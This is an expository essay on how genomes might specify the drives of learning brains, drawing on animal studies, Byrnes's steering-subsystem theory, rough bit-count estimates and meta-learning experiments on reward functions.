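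Gwynne and Rentz suggested in 1983 that the bottle's sheen resembled an unusually large female. *How urbanization affects sexual communication* describes this as speculation, and for decades nobody tested the effect of gloss on jewel beetles in the field. In *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026) tested it on a related species, *Temognatha bonvouloirii*, whose colours include blue. They hung pairs of blue traps, one glossy and one matte, near flowering eucalyptus trees and regularly swapped their positions. On sunny mornings, glossy traps caught at least one male an estimated 51 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for matte ones. On cloudy mornings, the researchers detected no difference.

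The total catches differed less. In sunshine, glossy traps caught 62 beetles and matte ones 54, so the evidence for gloss comes from the number of traps that caught at least one beetle. Franklin and colleagues found further support in a second experiment, in which they stuck replica beetles to trees and watched each for ten minutes. Glossy replicas attracted 1.3 beetles on average and matte ones 0.6. More than half of these encounters led to a mating attempt, but gloss didn't make an attempt more likely once a male had arrived. Gloss seems to help males find possible mates, and other features such as colour may help them decide whether to mate.

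Gloss worked as a cue because few other large, shiny objects lay on the ground in the Australian bush before people began to throw away bottles. The male beetle's inherited description of a female was good enough to distinguish her from everything else there. It failed when the surroundings changed, though the beetle had not. Nobody designed the bottle to deceive beetles, and an intensive search for whatever excites them most would probably find something that misleads them even more strongly.

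### Biases that steer learning

A newly hatched chick has to stay close to its mother, but the genome can't contain a picture of her. The chick learns what she looks like by imprinting, which means forming an attachment to something it sees early in life. As little as 15 minutes of exposure can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, and chicks in laboratories have imprinted on plastic cylinders and images on a monitor.

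Chicks have preferences before they have seen anything. Researchers can test for these by hatching chicks in darkness and recording what they approach when they first see. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists several preferences found this way, including red objects, things that start moving by themselves and patterns that resemble a face. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks preferred points of light that traced the motion of a walking animal to other moving patterns, whether the animal was a hen or a cat. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that chicks also prefer human faces to scrambled versions of them. Their inherited preferences are closer to a description of "something with a face that moves like an animal" than to a description of a hen.

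The preference and the learned attachment depend on partly different brain regions. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a region of the chick's forebrain critical for imprinting. Chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their attachment completely, but those that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, the chicken's presumed ancestor, kept some of theirs. Researchers later traced the remaining attraction to features of the head and neck, and eventually to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

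*No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a negative result for one proposed preference, but the general arrangement is well established. A few rough features hold the chick's attention long enough for it to learn the details from the hen, so the genome has to specify much less. This learning can be surprisingly abstract. *Filial Imprinting* describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape and then preferred a new matching pair to a mismatched one. The arrangement fails if the first suitable object a chick sees is a plastic cylinder, but outside laboratories that object is nearly always a hen.

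Monkeys appear to inherit a bias about what to fear. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that had never encountered a snake and showed little fear of snakes. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, they showed the monkeys videotapes of another monkey reacting with alarm, edited so that the same alarm appeared to be a reaction to a snake in one version and to flowers in the other. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers. Monkeys similarly learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

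To test whether the monkeys simply paid less attention to the flowers, Cook and Mineka trained monkeys to choose between the images for food. The monkeys learned this at a normal rate, so the bias seems to concern the link between a certain kind of object and fear. A monkey's genome therefore only has to make it ready to learn a fear of snakes from others, not afraid of them from birth. Where snakes are harmless and no monkeys fear them, the young don't acquire the fear. The bias is crude, since it worked with toys, and the experiments don't establish which features of a snake are responsible.

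Humans may use a statistical cue to recognise close relatives. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to one another. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides tested a version of this in 2007 by surveying roughly 600 people about their siblings. The longer two siblings had lived together as children, the stronger the aversion and the more willing they were to help each other. In older siblings who had seen their mother caring for the younger one as a baby, both effects were strong regardless of how long they had lived together. Seeing this care is strong evidence of a shared mother, but the younger child can't have seen it and has to rely on how long they lived together.

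Unrelated children who grow up together offer a natural test. On Israeli kibbutzim, children used to live in peer groups from infancy, and very few later married someone from their own group. In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl as a future wife for their son, and these marriages produced more children when the girl was older at adoption. In both places, growing up together seems to have led to aversion even though the couples were unrelated, and in Taiwan it did so against the family's wishes.

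The timing is less certain. Joseph Shepher, who studied the kibbutzim, concluded that the first six years of life were decisive. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that this conclusion rests on 14 marriages within peer groups. Eight of the couples had joined the same group after the age of six, but 12, including those eight, had done so after the age of three, so the same data could support a limit of three years.

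Other studies give mixed support. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* finds that living together influences relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness does. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* finds that having lived with a sister affected women's judgments of stories about incest, while having lived with a brother had no comparable effect. Its sample was small, and judging a story may not involve the same feeling as one's own aversion to incest. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* shows that people's choices about which pairings to avoid match the biological costs closely, but it leaves open whether cultural norms produce this pattern.

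If Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides are right, the rule itself is short. It needs a running total of time spent with each person in childhood, an extra signal for seeing one's mother with a newborn, and a connection from these to sexual aversion and generosity. It doesn't need a concept of genetic relatedness, which people have had for far less time than the aversion, but it relies on a brain that can already recognise individuals and remember them for years. Most of the information is probably in those abilities. Such a rule wouldn't produce aversion between siblings who grow up apart. The cue also has no obvious counterpart for values such as honesty or justice, which aren't marked by a smell, a shape or years of living together.

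## How genes could give a learning brain its goals

Simple inherited cues, such as years of living together, don't explain why people care about justice, their reputations or the fate of strangers. Explaining how genes lead people to care about these things would also give some idea of how many bits of genome that requires.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has one of the most detailed explanations of how genes could give a learning brain its goals. His series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, about AI systems that might one day work like brains, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and consists of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few smaller areas. Genes specify how it learns, but its connection strengths start out random and produce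 nothing useful until experience adjusts them. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and genes specify its logic.

Byrnes compares that logic to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that contains specific rules, such as which extra form a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. One such rule in biology is that when the body is short of food, the steering subsystem produces a feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the learning subsystem for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. Other rules work without any learning, such as the one that gives people goosebumps when they are cold.

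In this account, drives are the brain's reward function. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn in broadly similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the person's might reward social status. Similarly, one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data. Getting out of debt is a learned value, because no part of the steering subsystem detects debt.

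Byrnes argues that this is why mammals process the same sights twice. The visual cortex may come to contain neurons that respond to an expanding dark shape, but learning determines which ones, so genes can't wire them to an escape response in advance. The superior colliculus, which directs a mouse's flight from a looming disc, has its detector in a predictable place. But no inborn detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree, so animals need the learning system too. In fruit flies, smell signals similarly go both to the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours, and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

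Byrnes also points to sociopaths who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but don't care about the answers. He concludes that moral motivation depends on innate social drives and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. His evidence comes partly from knowing a couple of such people, but it fits the distinction Barnett and Yudkowsky both drew between understanding values and caring about them.

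### Where the cell types are

The two subsystems should look different, because a general learning machine can consist of many copies of one design, while a collection of special rules can't. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) argues that they do, using atlases of the mouse brain in which biologists sorted millions of cells into types by which genes were active in each. The first atlases of the whole brain appeared in 2023 and distinguished thousands of types of neuron.

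The atlases found the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where most small areas have distinctive types of their own. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons but reuse largely the same types, with modest local differences. The neuroscientist Richard Masland had once estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. A learning region that reuses types can grow by adding more of the same cells, much as a developer enlarges a neural network by adding layers of the same kind. The human cortex became twice as large as a chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, and copying would have made this possible with few new genetic instructions.

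Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, explained why innate circuits should need special cell types in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. For two neurons to connect without learning, they probably have to carry particular proteins that cause a synapse to form when they touch, so neurons that need different inborn partners must differ in their molecules. In the cortex, where learning adjusts the connections later, one set of instructions can serve for billions of cells.

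Some of these cells also appear to produce drives. Stimulating specific groups of them in rodents causes thirst, itch, nausea or a hunger for air, and people given electrical stimulation in the hypothalamus or midbrain have reported despair and shame.

A number of cell types is not a number of bits, but it permits a rough calculation. Suppose there are 5,000 types and each has inborn connections to 20 others. Naming one type takes log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, so the whole list takes

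5,000 × 20 × 12.3 ≈ 1.2 million bits

A complete table recording whether each type connects to each of the others would take 25 million bits. Both totals would fit easily into the roughly half a billion bits of functional DNA. But the 20 connections are only an assumption, and the list leaves out how strong the connections are and what makes each type different.

Counting cell types could also overstate the amount of innate logic. Related types share most of their instructions, and some molecular differences may do nothing. For instance, hypothalamic neurons that suppress eating appear to make traces of the substances that promote it, probably because completely preventing this would bring little benefit. Many cell types deep in the brain also have nothing to do with values. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing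 to keep food out of the airway.

The atlases are good evidence that innate wiring is concentrated outside the cortex, but much weaker evidence about how large the value specification is. When Patel asked how many bases of DNA go into this wiring, Marblestone didn't know, though he suggested looking at how many genes distinguish the deep cell types and how much of the genome those genes occupy. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* isn't an independent test of Byrnes's theory, since its authors thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing.

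### A rough size for the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus takes up about 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3 percent of the human brain, and helps to control eating, drinking, body temperature, growth, stress, sex and parental care. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that a reasonably comprehensive account of its rules would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program. He says it would certainly not take millions, and points out that humans have only about 25,000 genes to build the entire brain and body.

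To convert this into bits, take 3,000 lines of 40 characters each. At 8 bits per character a line takes 320 bits, but code is repetitive, so assume that compression reduces this to 100. The total is then

3,000 × 100 = 300,000 bits

or about 37 kilobytes. That is 0.06 percent of the functional genome, and equivalent to about 12 of the 21,000 pages of text that the functional genome could hold. Two thousand lines at 50 bits each would take 100,000 bits, and 5,000 lines at 300 bits each would take 1.5 million, so the estimate could easily be three times too high or five times too low even if Byrnes's guess is right.

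A different calculation gives a similar figure. Larry Swanson's group divided each side of the hypothalamus into 65 regions. One region, the arcuate nucleus, contains at least a dozen populations of neurons that do different things. If every region had a dozen, each side would have 780 populations. They communicate partly through neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that spread through the brain and act for minutes. There are more than 100 known neuropeptides. Recording which of 100 neuropeptides each population releases, and which it responds to, would take 780 × 200, or 156,000 bits. But most regions may have fewer populations than the arcuate nucleus, and the figure doesn't include the rules for when to release each neuropeptide.

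The 300,000 bits are a conditional description length. A line such as "reduce sex drive" is short only for a decoder that already has a sex drive to reduce, along with the glands, nerves and sensors the other lines refer to. The figure also leaves out the learning subsystem's learning methods and the brainstem, which probably contains much of the logic for detecting cues and producing movements. But it includes control of urine and body temperature, which few people would count as values. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the size of human drives, but it is much more informative than the size of the genome.

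### Compact drives or a long list

People who accept Byrnes's division disagree about whether a specification of this size is short or long. Patel suggested that evolution could build an intelligent creature with so little genetic information because a reward function is very compact. Each reward might be a single line of code, and a thousand lines take up hardly any space. At 100 bits per line, they would come to 100,000 bits. A reader of Byrnes's work went further, suggesting that someone's love of a sport might come from little more than an innate interest in fast-moving objects and the smell of grass, followed by a lot of learning.

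Marblestone emphasised how much those lines would have to cover, including spiders, friends, mothers, mates and eye contact. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* likewise describes the steering subsystem as a collection of special cases that natural selection had to add one by one, and says it contains many drives that oppose and restrain one another. It suggests that current AI systems are hard to align because they lack anything comparable, a problem it calls "architectural under-specification". Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer.

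The two views are compatible on the number of bits, since 300,000 bits is tiny compared with a brain and enormous compared with AlphaZero's reward for winning. But AI training doesn't lack bits. A reward model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, more than 50,000 times the estimate for the hypothalamus. If something is missing, it is more likely the way the drives are organised, with separate signals that check one another and respond to the state of the body.

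Natural selection's long list of special cases also fails at times, because a longer list helps only if it includes the case that arises. Refined sugar and social media now exploit people's innate appetites for energy-rich food and social approval. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so in a warmer climate the migration no longer matches plant growth.

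### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

An inborn detector for sweetness or a looming shape is easy enough to imagine. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that anything much more abstract is out of the genome's direct reach. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn abstract concepts such as death during their lives, probably in the cortex.
2. The neurons that come to represent a concept, and the way they represent it, differ unpredictably from one brain to another.
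3. To attach a value directly to a concept, the genome would have to specify a circuit that becomes active when the person thinks of that concept and stays inactive otherwise.
4. Since the genome can't specify where such a circuit should connect, it can't directly make people fear death, care about their families, resent cheats or want status.

Turner reached this view by thinking about AI. Suppose a developer wants a system to value trees, and expects it to learn a concept of trees much like ours. Before training, the developer can't write code that will find this concept in the network and count how many trees the system believes there are. The genome has the same problem with a brain that hasn't developed yet. But the nerve cells in the eyes are in predictable places, so Turner accepts that genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces.

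The 20-bit pointer to "elephant" works only if the sender and receiver share a numbered list of concepts. A brain builds its list after birth, and the numbering differs from person to person, so even a genome with ample room for the number would have no way to contain the right one.

Turner considered whether concepts form in consistent places. Edge detectors form in one part of the cortex, shape detectors might form near them, and the concept of a person might form at some predictable distance from both. But in people who are blind from birth, the cortex develops a very different layout. A circuit connected to the usual place for "person" would receive signals about something else, yet blind people care about others just as sighted people do. One commenter replied that a change in the brain's physical layout might not change where a concept sits in relation to others, and that nobody understands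 the brain well enough to tell.

Turner first estimated a less than 4 percent chance that the genome had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. After a discussion with a critic, he estimated about an 8 percent chance that it had access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3 percent, partly because of older research on chicks. The biologist Konrad Lorenz regarded their pecking as innate, but in the 1950s his critic Daniel Lehrman pointed to research by Kuo that had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Behaviour that seems to come from a ready-made circuit can therefore be the result of a long process of development.

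### Indirect routes

Turner's critics mostly agreed that genes can't contain the location of a concept, but thought genes might reach concepts in other ways. One argued that the body had solved much of the problem before the cortex existed, since animals without complex brains already regulated hunger and responded to danger. On this view, when more powerful learning systems evolved, they learned partly to predict these bodily signals, so their concepts became connected to the signals as they formed. This is why just thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon can produce a physical feeling of fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

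Another critic suggested that genes could identify a concept by example. A genome might contain compressed versions of ten pictures of trees and attach a value to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. For death, the examples could be what follows serious illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what leaves other creatures powerless. Turner doubted that these concepts would be any easier to find than death itself. A supporter of his added that children often have to be taught that death isn't just a long sleep, which would be surprising if they had an innate aversion to it. The supporter also argued that anyone with other goals already has a reason to avoid dying.

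The method would take few bits. Ten examples of 1,000 bits each come to 10,000 bits per concept, so 1,000 concepts would need 10 million. But a brain would also need a process that searches its neurons for the best match, and nobody in the discussion identified one.

Cruder methods may work well enough. As with imprinting in chicks, a simple cue can start learning that ends in a precise concept. A child's brain might associate reward with the face it sees most often in infancy, which nearly always belongs to a parent. Turner and his supporters accepted that such things happen and denied only that this amounts to finding the concept "family" in a finished brain.

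Much of the dispute was therefore about the word "inaccessible". One critic complained that people might disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. Another proposed dropping the distinction, treating the adult's values as a function V(G, E) of the genome G and the environment E, and asking how many bits of V depend on G and how many on E.

That seems the better question for counting bits. If a human genome in a normal environment reliably leads to concern for family, then it specifies concern for family for that decoder, however indirect the process. Turner's argument rules out a short specification that works as a pointer to the concept, but not a short set of instructions that leads the brain to learn the concept itself.

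### The heritability of values

In *The heritability of human values*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory, the account of how people acquire values that Turner helped to develop. He objected that it gives genes too small a role and is close to a blank-slate view. Behaviour geneticists, who compare people of different degrees of relatedness, find that genetic differences account for a significant share of the differences in adults' values, and that growing up in the same family accounts for much less than one might expect.

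A defender of shard theory replied that the theory concerns how genes influence values, not how strongly. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. Genes can have this effect without specifying any particular value, just as they can make people more likely to play basketball by making them tall. A commenter on Miller's essay likewise said that genes might produce a fear of death indirectly, through learning, but thought it implausible that they wire neurons representing death directly to the brain's fear circuits.

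Heritability is also easy to misread as a measure of how much of a trait is innate. *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes* (2022) stresses that it is a correlation and doesn't divide a trait between nature and nurture. Having two legs is innate, but its heritability is close to zero because most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or disease. Culture can have the opposite effect and make a trait look more innate than it is. Most studies compare people within a single culture, so whatever that culture teaches all of them doesn't show up as a difference.

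For the same reason, heritability is a poor guide to description length. If people differed genetically only in the strengths of 100 drives, and each strength took 10 bits to record, those 1,000 bits could account for all the heritable differences in their values. That would be true whether the description they share took 100,000 bits or 100 million.

One commenter suggested a more telling test, which is to look for a gene that changes how its carriers think about seeking power and has no other effect on their behaviour. Such a gene would show that the genome has some control over that specific concept, even if only indirectly. It would be hard to show that the gene had no other effects.

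### Training a link to a concept

Byrnes accepts that genes can't encode in advance where a concept will form, but his *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes a way for a brain to attach innate reactions to concepts anyway. He imagines the contents of the cortex as a huge set of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One entry might mean that somebody has just insulted you. Somehow that entry has to trigger an innate reaction in a steering subsystem that contains no concept of an insult.

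His solution starts with inborn detectors for cues. For example, a detector in the brainstem might respond to small, dark things that scuttle, and it comes with a fixed connection to a reaction, such as flinching and a racing heart. It will sometimes respond to a centipede or miss a spider that is sitting still.

The detector then trains what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, a group of neurons that receives input from many learned concepts and tries to predict the reaction. The simplest rule that would do this is

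output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

change in wᵢ = η × (s − output) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if concept i is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, s is 1 if the innate reaction occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and η sets the speed of learning. Byrnes doesn't commit himself to this particular formula.

Suppose a child meets a spider in the garden, η is 0.5 and both connections start at zero. "Spider" and "garden" are both active and the detector causes a flinch, so both connections rise to 0.5. The next day the child is in the garden without a spider and doesn't flinch. The predictor's output of 0.5 is too high, so the connection from "garden" falls to 0.25. If the two kinds of day keep alternating, the connection from "spider" approaches 1 and the one from "garden" approaches zero. The predictor can also set off the reaction by itself. When somebody says "there's a spider on your back",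 the word "spider" activates the concept and the child flinches, although the detector in the brainstem has registered nothing.

The genome specifies the detector, the reaction and the learning rule. It doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent "spider", because the learning rule finds them wherever they have formed. Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, according to Marblestone's article in the magazine Asterisk. If a standard predictor already exists, choosing which of 1,000 reactions it predicts takes 10 bits, and choosing which of 100 areas supplies its input takes about 7. A thousand predictors would then need about 17,000 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the detectors and reactions.

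A person may be thinking about something else when the spider appears. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, and without some safeguard, the predictor would learn to associate her with fear. Byrnes suggests that the detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what is in front of them.

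Fear of spiders may not need an innate fear reaction. A comment on the essay *Heritability* describes later research suggesting that people are born with a tendency to notice things that look like spiders and snakes, and come to fear them because they have more chances to learn something frightening about them. That would be a learning bias like the one Cook and Mineka found in monkeys, and would need fewer inborn parts than Byrnes's version.

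### From spiders to other people's feelings

Caring about other people requires reacting to what they feel, which no detector can observe directly. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that a predictor first learns from a person's own feelings which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure or distress. It also proposes separate detectors that respond to signs of another human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species).

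For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts the cortex off from the person's own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment then has to come from thinking about the other person. If your boss Zoe looks miserable, the predictor that learned from your own misery becomes active, and because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats the misery as Zoe's. The predictor must not learn during that moment. Otherwise, feeling fine yourself would count as an error, and the predictor would gradually stop responding to the misery of others.

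The steering subsystem can now turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. In its simplest form, the rule is

reward = a × f × p

where p is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for distress), f runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and a measures how aroused the person is by the encounter, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. A friend's distress feels bad and an enemy's distress feels good, so a single circuit produces both compassion and spite.

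Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want others to like them. It is most active when someone makes eye contact or tries to get your attention, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. So you often learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. If Byrnes is right, compassion, spite and the wish for admiration need only one circuit, so a list of human drives could be longer than a description of the circuits behind them.

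The circuit also shows how values could be heritable without genes for particular values. Some people may react weakly to a voice across the room but strongly to eye contact. Their circuit would be active mostly when others were thinking about them, so they would learn to care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. A genetic difference in general arousal could therefore shift the balance between two values. Byrnes suspects that thrill-seekers care more about status for this reason, but he hasn't checked.

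### From a face to a reputation

Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No gene can refer to scientists, so this example is a good test of whether Byrnes's mechanism could produce an abstract concern.

The process would begin in infancy, when a detector responds to a parent's face. The baby looks at the parent, and the flag for thinking about another person comes on. The baby's cortex learns what a smile or a frown means, partly because it has learned to represent the baby's own pleasure and distress. Once it has, a parent's smile brings a reward and a frown brings a negative reward. Since parents often smile or frown at something the child has done, the child also learns to behave in ways that please them.

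As the child grows up, her cortex learns new concepts such as "teacher", "expert" and "my field", which become inputs to the predictors. Just thinking of someone can turn on the flag, as the word "spider" can cause a flinch. Years later, now a researcher, she is alone at her desk when she finds an error in a paper she has published. She imagines a scientist she admires reading the paper. The thought turns on the flag, her cortex represents the scientist's disappointment, and her arousal rises because his opinion matters to her. The steering subsystem produces a strong negative reward, so she writes to the journal to correct the error.

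In this example, the genome contributed the face detector, the flag, the rule for combining signals and the predictors' method of learning, while experience contributed the scientist, the paper and the idea of an error. After enough such episodes, the researcher may care about accuracy even when nobody could find out, which would be a learned value with no innate counterpart. But a researcher with the same genes who had learned that the scientist admires bold claims and never checks them might have kept quiet about the error. The mechanism makes people care about the opinions of those who matter to them, so much of what they end up valuing depends on who those people are.

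### What remains untested

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about his accounts of particular social instincts, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the flag for thinking about other people is, but his best guess is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He used to think that people crave admiration from those they admire, and now thinks they crave it from those whose opinion has high stakes for them. He changed his mind because the new version fits everyday experience better, which is weaker support than an experiment would provide.

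The best evidence for the general design comes from other animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, as we would expect if the fly trains many separate predictors. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond according to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from an older bird. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. An innate drive in these birds therefore uses a learned memory of a particular song.

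The evidence for compassion is less specific. Rats will release a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly towards it, as we would expect if the circuit exists. Byrnes admits that something simpler could explain this, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited, but this doesn't show that mice represent one another's feelings.

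The theory makes the testable prediction that social instincts respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, and never to what they see or believe. This is because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and pleasure but none for, for example, a saxophone that someone else is looking at. To find the flag, Byrnes proposes an experiment in which researchers would locate an inborn face detector, trace where it sends its signals, and study each of those targets. Marblestone thinks that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

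A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would also help estimate the number of bits. Researchers would still have to work out what each circuit in the steering subsystem does, write the rules as a program, and check that the program reproduces the animal's drives. Until then, the figure of 300,000 bits rests on one researcher's guess about how long that program would be.

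## Reward functions and learning rules found by search

A computer can try thousands of reward functions, run a simulated animal's life with each, and keep the one that led to the best life. Because a programmer has written down every candidate, these experiments give exact bit counts for reward functions that work, though only for a particular learner in a particular small world.

### Two loops, and how far they resemble evolution

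Researchers call this kind of search meta-learning, or learning to learn. The inner loop is a single lifetime, in which an agent learns from experience. The outer loop compares many lifetimes and adjusts what each new agent starts with. This may be its weights, its reward function or its learning rule, which is the formula that turns experience into weight changes.

Like evolution, the outer loop tends to store whatever stays useful from one lifetime to the next and leaves the rest to learning. But a person chooses the outer loop's measure of success, and many outer loops use information that natural selection doesn't have. Some are Lamarckian, like the experiments with compressed genomes, and others use calculus to work out how a small change in the inheritance would have altered what the agent learned. Some genetic algorithms instead leave out learning and select among networks that never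 change during their lifetimes, which *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) compares to freezing a brain's connections at birth.

Midler and Vazquez kept the two loops separate. Each network trained briefly, and its score after training determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the weights their parent had before training, with small random changes. After 2,000 generations, the networks could balance a pole for about 5 steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. On another task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, 4,000 generations brought no visible improvement either. But the evolved network then needed only 148 rounds of ordinary training to master the task, compared with 1,597 for a network that hadn't evolved.

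Selection had apparently made the networks readier to learn, although this didn't show in their performance. The editors of *eLife* called the evidence incomplete. The 148 rounds did not vary at all between repeats, which suggests that every repeat began from the same evolved network. Each generation inherited a full set of weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether inheriting less would have worked better.

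### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the search for a reward function a formal definition. Take a learning agent A, a set R of reward functions it could use, and a range of environments. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, as reproductive success does for an animal. If h is the history of A's life in a randomly chosen environment with reward r, the optimal reward is

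r* = the r in R that gives the highest average F(h)

The agent never sees F and learns only from r. One candidate in R rewards whatever F counts, so r* can't do worse on average than that candidate. The experiments tested how much better r* could do.

One simulated world is a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from life to life. Fitness goes up by one each time the agent eats. Drinking doesn't raise fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at every step. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions on an agent that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring.

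The best function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. The 0.04 difference works as a drive to drink, even though water isn't part of F. Every function that beat the best purely food-based reward included some penalty for thirst, but functions that made drinking too rewarding kept the agent from eating often enough.

Choosing one of 3,240 reward functions takes 11.7 bits. A second world, in which the agent had to open boxes to get food, had 54,000 candidates, or 15.7 bits. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less beside a half-open box than elsewhere, so the agent spent those 10,000 steps opening boxes, which a psychologist might call play if an animal did it. By the time food appeared, the agent had already learned where to go.

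These figures are description lengths for drives, conditional on a decoder that already has a learning method and sensors for hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes. The reward also does not specify where the two boxes are. They can be in any of six pairs of corners, and each agent has to learn which pair.

A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described a world in which the designer's own measure of success was a terrible reward. A bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until it reaches it, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The reward has two parts:

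reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is a bonus for doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | a | b | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

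The bird plans its route using a model that assumes its current observations contain all the relevant information. After finding a worm, it expects more food in the same place, and it usually gets stuck if it is rewarded only for eating. Acting at random works better because it keeps the bird moving. The best reward makes the bird search the corridors systematically, even though its model is just as wrong.

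Only the ratio of a to b affects what this bird does, so its reward can be recorded as an angle, which takes about 8.5 bits to the nearest degree. But the designers had already supplied the count c because they expected it to encourage exploration. A decoder without that count would also need a description of it.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. With enough time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method, an agent rewarded only for food would eventually learn the best behaviour. This matters for robustness because a reward chosen to suit one learner may not suit a better one. A bird that could see the worms wouldn't need the novelty bonus, and the bonus might sometimes lead it away from food, though the experiments didn't test this.

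The experiments varied how much the reward could express. The most restricted class allowed a positive number for eating and zero for everything else, the next allowed any two numbers, and the most general gave each combination of conditions its own number. The most general class did best, so in this case a longer specification was better. But the best reward in a class is always at least as good as the best in any smaller class it contains, and each agent lived in the same kind of world that the search had used. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reward would transfer best to a different world.

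### Inherited goals and inherited actions

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let goals evolve in 1991, without anyone choosing the best reward by hand. Their simulated agents lived in a world of plants, predators, walls and trees that offered shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network decided where to move, and its inherited weights changed with experience. The evaluation network judged how good the current situation was, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. The agent learned from the difference

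r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

where E is the evaluation network's output. Whatever made things better by the agent's inherited standards became more likely to happen again.

Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved survived longest, and that those that only learned outlasted those that only evolved. In runs of more than 3 million steps, they also saw the Baldwin effect. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, but the habit became innate in their descendants.

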